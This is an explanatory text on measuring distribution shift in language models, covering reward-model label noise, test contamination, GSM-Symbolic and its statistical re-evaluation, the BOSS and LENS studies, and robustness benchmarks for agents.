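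Random tokens are an easy kind of noise, like symmetric noise in image labels. Peng and Jin ran a more realistic test, using the output of a partly trained model as the flawed targets. At a 50% error rate, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarising news articles. They suggest that a long article constrains the right summary more than a sentence constrains its translation, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

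Developers also train language models on *preference labels*, which record which of two answers a person considered better. A reward model trained on these labels is a two-class classifier, so the formula for measured error applies if the mistakes are random. Suppose raters pick the worse answer 25% of the time. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs will then agree with the raters on only 70%, and a perfect one on 75%. Developers usually train reward models with a form of log loss, and this noise then shrinks the gap between the two answers' scores. If careful raters would prefer one answer 99% of the time, the noisy labels favour it only 74.5% of the time. The gap, in logits, falls from 4.6 to 1.1, so the model can barely distinguish a clear preference from a moderate one.

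Random mistakes would leave the order of the answers intact. But if raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, r(x) is above one half for those pairs, and more labels of the same kind will teach the reward model the mistake more reliably. Sometimes raters want different things from an answer, so the pair has no single right label. The definition of noise tolerance requires a right label for comparison, so it doesn't apply to such pairs.

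## How is shift measured when a language model's training data are unknown?

Measures that compare a source with a target need a known source. A hospital that trains a pneumonia model can hold back some of its X-rays for testing and check how far another hospital's images differ from its own. Someone who evaluates a large language model usually can't do this, because companies train these models on huge collections of web pages, books and code and often publish little about what the collections contain. The evaluator then has no held-out source data for measuring ID accuracy and no source distribution P to use in a distance formula.

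The training data may also include the test itself, a problem called *contamination*. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the questions in a published test and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76%. If an evaluator rewrites the questions so that memorised answers no longer help, the score falls to 70%. The evaluator could mistake this six-point drop for fragility, when it only removes the gain from memorisation. Contamination can also hide a real drop if the memorised questions are in the test that the evaluator treats as OOD.

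Some researchers assume a shift rather than measure it. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, assumes that its test sets are OOD for the models it examines.

### Unfamiliar to which stage of training?

Developers train a language model in stages. They first use general text (pretraining), then instructions paired with good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and often people's preferences between answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that a single source distribution is too coarse for such a model. They give each stage k its own distribution and call an input x OOD for that stage if it is unlikely there, for instance if

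p_k(x) < τ_k

where p_k(x) is the probability of x in the data for stage k and τ_k is a threshold. An input is OOD for the whole model if it is OOD for some stage that matters to the task.

A coding request in an unusual format might resemble a lot of pretraining text but nothing in the instruction data. If the model fails on it, the model likely has the knowledge but hasn't learned to follow such requests, so more pretraining text would probably not help.

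This definition makes claims more precise, but they often still can't be tested. Wang and colleagues call a stage's data unobservable if no sample is available, and partially observable if people have only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset. In both cases an outsider can at best guess p_k(x). The definition also applies to one input at a time. Like the nearest-neighbour distance, it therefore misses changes in proportions, such as a different mix of scanners.

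Wang and colleagues also point out that no adjustment to a model can supply a fact that is missing from all its data, but a system that searches the web can look it up. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to test the model alone or with its tools.

Without a known source, researchers use several substitutes, each with its own assumption.

| Substitute | Example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
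| New data | Questions written after the training data end | The new questions are as hard as the old ones |
| Rewritten tests | Known problems with new names and numbers | Rewriting changes how familiar a problem is, but not how hard |
| Distant datasets | Test sets chosen to differ from a fine-tuning set | The model did not see them in pretraining |
| Controlled training | A model that researchers train on data they choose | The results carry over to models trained on other data |

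### New and rewritten tests

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) concluded that change over time is the only confirmed shift for large language models. It recommended testing a model on data released after its *cutoff*, the date its developers stopped collecting training data.

Testing a model on data published after its training cutoff guards against memorised answers if the cutoff is accurate and covers every stage of training. But new data may be similar to old data. If this year's school mathematics exam is much like last year's, a good score shows that the model can solve new problems, but not that it copes with a shift. If the score falls from 80% to 70%, the cause could be memorised answers to the old exam, unfamiliar topics in the new one, or harder questions. Comparing students' scores on the two exams would help show whether the new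 one was harder. The new exam may also not guard against memorisation for long, because developers may train their next model on it.

Researchers can also rewrite an old test instead of waiting for a new one. In the best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions from each template, for a total of 5,000 problems. In another set, they added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. When a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, some models subtracted those five from the total.

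They tested 25 models, including these three:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original set was towards the upper end of the scores on the 50 rewritten sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesised that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot truly reason.

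Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison of original and rewritten problems with 20 of the open models. They used a statistical method that allows some problems to be harder than others, and found a significant change for only eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original problems as exact, but a score of 87% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under different statistical assumptions. A model with a non-significant result may still have done slightly worse on the rewritten problems, since 100 problems are too few to detect a small loss.

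Długosz and colleagues also found that the rewritten problems contained larger numbers. Once they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The rewriting had therefore made the arithmetic harder as well as the problems less familiar. This also weakens the argument from 21 models out of 25, because all the models answered the same problems, and a slightly easier original set would have raised all their scores.

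Other researchers have tried to prevent such a change in difficulty. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaces the names of software tools with synonyms, and several reviewers check that each new name keeps the meaning and makes the action neither easier nor harder.

GSM-Symbolic is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the names and numbers in the problems were changed, and frontier models can now solve problems much harder than grade-school math. The re-evaluation covers only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

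Rewriting can still reveal differences on harder tasks. *A2RBench* (2026) contains automatically generated abstract reasoning puzzles, some of which also have versions with different symbols. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, solved 41% and 39% of all the tasks. Changing the symbols lowered Gemini's accuracy by 4.6 points and GPT-5's by 17.7. *A2RBench* treats this drop as a sign that a model relies on familiar symbols. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation here than for GSM8K, because the puzzles are new.

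### Datasets chosen for their distance

Yuan and colleagues built BOSS, a benchmark that treats a fine-tuning set as the source. It has five language tasks, each with one source dataset and three target datasets. They chose large, varied source datasets, and target datasets that differed in origin and meaning and caused large drops in performance.

To measure difference in meaning, they used a model that turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the embeddings in each dataset and calculated the cosine similarity of the averages, where 100 means the averages point in the same direction. To measure the loss, they fine-tuned the model T5-large on the source dataset. The source for judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral was Amazon reviews. T5-large was right on 91% of these.

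| Candidate target dataset | Similarity to Amazon reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DSC (product reviews) | 86 | 96% |
| DynaSent (sentences chosen or written to be difficult) | 57 | 47% |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 49 | 89% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 37 | 93% |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 34 | 75% |
| SemEval (tweets) | 25 | 50% |

Similarity predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of 0.39 across the six datasets. The model was nearly twice as accurate on IMDb as on DynaSent, even though IMDb is much less similar to the source. DSC and IMDb are easier because they have no neutral reviews, and DynaSent is hard because of how its makers selected the sentences.

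The final benchmark, BOSS, uses DynaSent, SST and SemEval. Yuan and colleagues chose datasets partly for how much they lower performance, so the average drop on BOSS doesn't estimate the drop from a typical change of dataset.

Because they knew the fine-tuning set, researchers could plot target performance against source performance, as others had done for images. Target performance usually rose linearly with source performance, but not always. When models judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on one target set first fell and then rose as source accuracy increased. On toxic comments altered to fool a model, target accuracy fell throughout as source accuracy rose.

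Yuan and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models. On DynaSent, GPT-3.5 Turbo with a few Amazon examples in its prompt was right 77% of the time, compared with 47% for the fine-tuned model. On Amazon reviews, the fine-tuned model was slightly better, at 91% against 88%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's smaller drop in accuracy may not mean it is more robust, because, as Yuan and colleagues warn, nobody knows which of the datasets are out of distribution for the large models, whose pretraining may have included them.

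Training a model from scratch removes this doubt. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model this way on simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typing errors, so adding errors to a chosen share of the words creates a shift of known size that was absent from training. Researchers can't afford to do this with a large model, so they more often fine-tune an existing one on known data. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) trains tool-using models on 6,050 examples in an artificial environment where researchers can change one feature at a time.

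### Real users' prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned models on one set of real users' prompts and tested them on another. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept about 479,000 English prompts, each with its first response, and split them in three ways.

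- **Time.** They divided the prompts into 12 equal periods, which they call months, trained on prompts up to one month and tested on a later month. This gave 64 pairs of training and test data.
- **User group.** They grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, using internet addresses to stand for users. Eight groups had enough data, which gave 56 pairs.
- **Place.** They used nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo, which gave 72 pairs.

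The 192 pairs involve 27 training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) on each, producing 81 models. They used 10,000 prompts for each time period or user group and about 5,000 for each place, and trained the models to imitate the OpenAI responses.

For each test set they also fine-tuned a comparison model, which they call an oracle, from the same base model. They trained it on other prompts from the test set's own user group or place, or from all months up to and including the test month. The method resembles the target drop, which also compares a model with one trained on the target. But open-ended prompts have no single right answer, so GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to 100 prompts per pair and chose the better one or declared a tie. With three base models, this came to 57,600 comparisons.

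The source-trained models lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This rate measures how often their answers were worse, not how far their accuracy fell. A model whose answers were always slightly worse than its rival's would lose every comparison, even if all its answers were useful. Two equally good models would also each lose up to half the time, so a loss rate above zero does not by itself show harm.

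### How far apart are two sets of prompts?

Seegmiller and Preum measured the distance between training and test prompts in four ways. The most informative was *MAUVE* (2021), which its developers designed for comparing machine-written with human text. The method first sorts the embeddings of all the prompts into clusters, so that each set of prompts becomes a list of shares, P for the source and Q for the target. It then mixes the two in every proportion λ from 0 to 1:

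R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

For each mixture, it calculates the KL divergence of P and of Q from R_λ and plots the point

( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R_λ)) )

where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for very different ones. Every true mixture contains everything in both sets, so its divergences are finite even where the ordinary KL divergence would be infinite.

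Suppose there are only two clusters, short questions and long templates. If their shares are 90% and 10% in the source but 40% and 60% in the target, MAUVE is about 0.49 with the usual scaling constant, c = 5. The score depends on c and on the clustering, so results from studies with different settings aren't comparable.

The *Δ-score* is the chance that a random target prompt is at least as typical of the source as a random source prompt. It is 0.5 when there is no shift and lower when there is one. *BLEU* measures how many short word sequences the two sets share. *Perplexity* measures how poorly the source-trained model predicts the target prompts. The table gives averages over the three base models, and the last row shows the distances for 72 pairs of random samples.

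| Split | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – |

Perplexity separated the splits less clearly, and for user groups it was slightly lower than for random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that pretraining leads the model to assign high probability to most prompts. Perplexity under their definition is at least 1, but the printed values are all below 0.02, so those values must be on another scale.

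Distance did not predict performance across the three splits. User groups were closer together than time periods by every measure, but their models lost twice as often. Places were much further apart than user groups, but their models lost at almost the same rate.

Distance was more useful within a split. The longer the gap between training and test months, the further apart the prompts were and the more comparisons the source-trained model tended to lose. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two places (MAUVE 0.54), and a model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's, compared with an average of 88% for shifts between places.

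Part of the difference between the splits comes from the design. When the source model was trained on months 0 to 2 and tested on month 5, the comparison model was trained on prompts from months 0 to 5. Half of those prompts came from the source model's training months, and only about a sixth came from the test month. For user groups and places, all the comparison model's training prompts came from the target. The time result is also close to a draw, since two equally good models with the same number of ties would each have lost about 41%.

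The results for user groups and places are surprisingly one-sided. Better training data in some groups can't explain them. Each pair of groups was tested in both directions, so a model with better data would also have outperformed the other group's model on that group's prompts, and hardly any did. Repetition may be one cause. Heavy users often sent variations of the same template, and although Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts out of the training data, close variants could have remained. The prompts from a place may also reflect a few people's habits. Both Pennsylvania prompts in the paper's examples are requests for scripts about American college sport, and one Paris prompt is in French, despite the restriction to English. The paper gives only distances for the random samples, not loss rates, which would have shown how the method behaves without a shift.

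The judge could also affect the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the scoring rule and the judge as part of a language-model benchmark's distribution. On that view, replacing GPT-4o with another judge would change the test, even if the prompts stayed the same.

### From small models to large ones

Both models in each LENS comparison have the same pretraining, so the pretraining data, whatever they contained, can't by themselves explain why one fine-tuned version beats the other. LENS is therefore good evidence that the choice of fine-tuning prompts matters for small models, though the size of the effect is less certain.

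Seegmiller and Preum's results are much weaker evidence about the largest deployed models. Few developers of general-purpose models would fine-tune on 5,000 prompts from one city. Their instruction data probably cover many kinds of user, so a new group of users would be a smaller shift. Seegmiller and Preum emphasise smaller models with a dedicated group of users, such as those for customer service or medical dialogue. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 89% of comparisons across user groups, no better than the 88% lost by the 7-billion one. But a comparison of two small models is weak evidence about models many times larger.

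### Frontier models under changed conditions

For frontier models, evaluators can change the conditions of a task and record exactly what they changed, without knowing the training data. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives a simple score for models that act as agents:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / original accuracy, 1)

If an agent completes 60% of tasks normally and 45% when some of its tools fail, its score is 0.75. The score is capped at 1, so an improvement counts the same as no change.

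Rabanser and colleagues found scores near 1 on the customer-service benchmark when tools failed or the environment changed slightly. Rewording the instructions sharply lowered several models' scores on the benchmark of web research and file work. They note that their tests leave out some disruptions agents face in use, such as an update to the software a tool connects to.

*AgentPerturb* (October 2026) found larger losses. It tested ten frontier models from seven providers on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. It paired every original task with several altered versions, each with one documented change, for a total of 300 altered runs per model on each benchmark. All models used the same software to carry out the tasks, and each benchmark's own grader scored both the original and altered versions.

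Every model scored lower under the changed conditions. The average loss was 21.8% of the original score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much. The models' robustness ranking also depended on the benchmark. Kimi-K3 was the most robust on APEX-Agents but only average on Toolathlon.

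Some of these differences may be due to chance, since agents often get different results when they repeat the same task. If each of the 25 original tasks counts as a single pass or fail, a score of 64% has a standard error of nearly ten percentage points. The average losses are more reliable because they combine ten models and thousands of runs.

These losses measure sensitivity to specific changes, not to distance from the training data. If a developer trained the model on many examples of failing tools, the altered task could be as close to the training data as the original.
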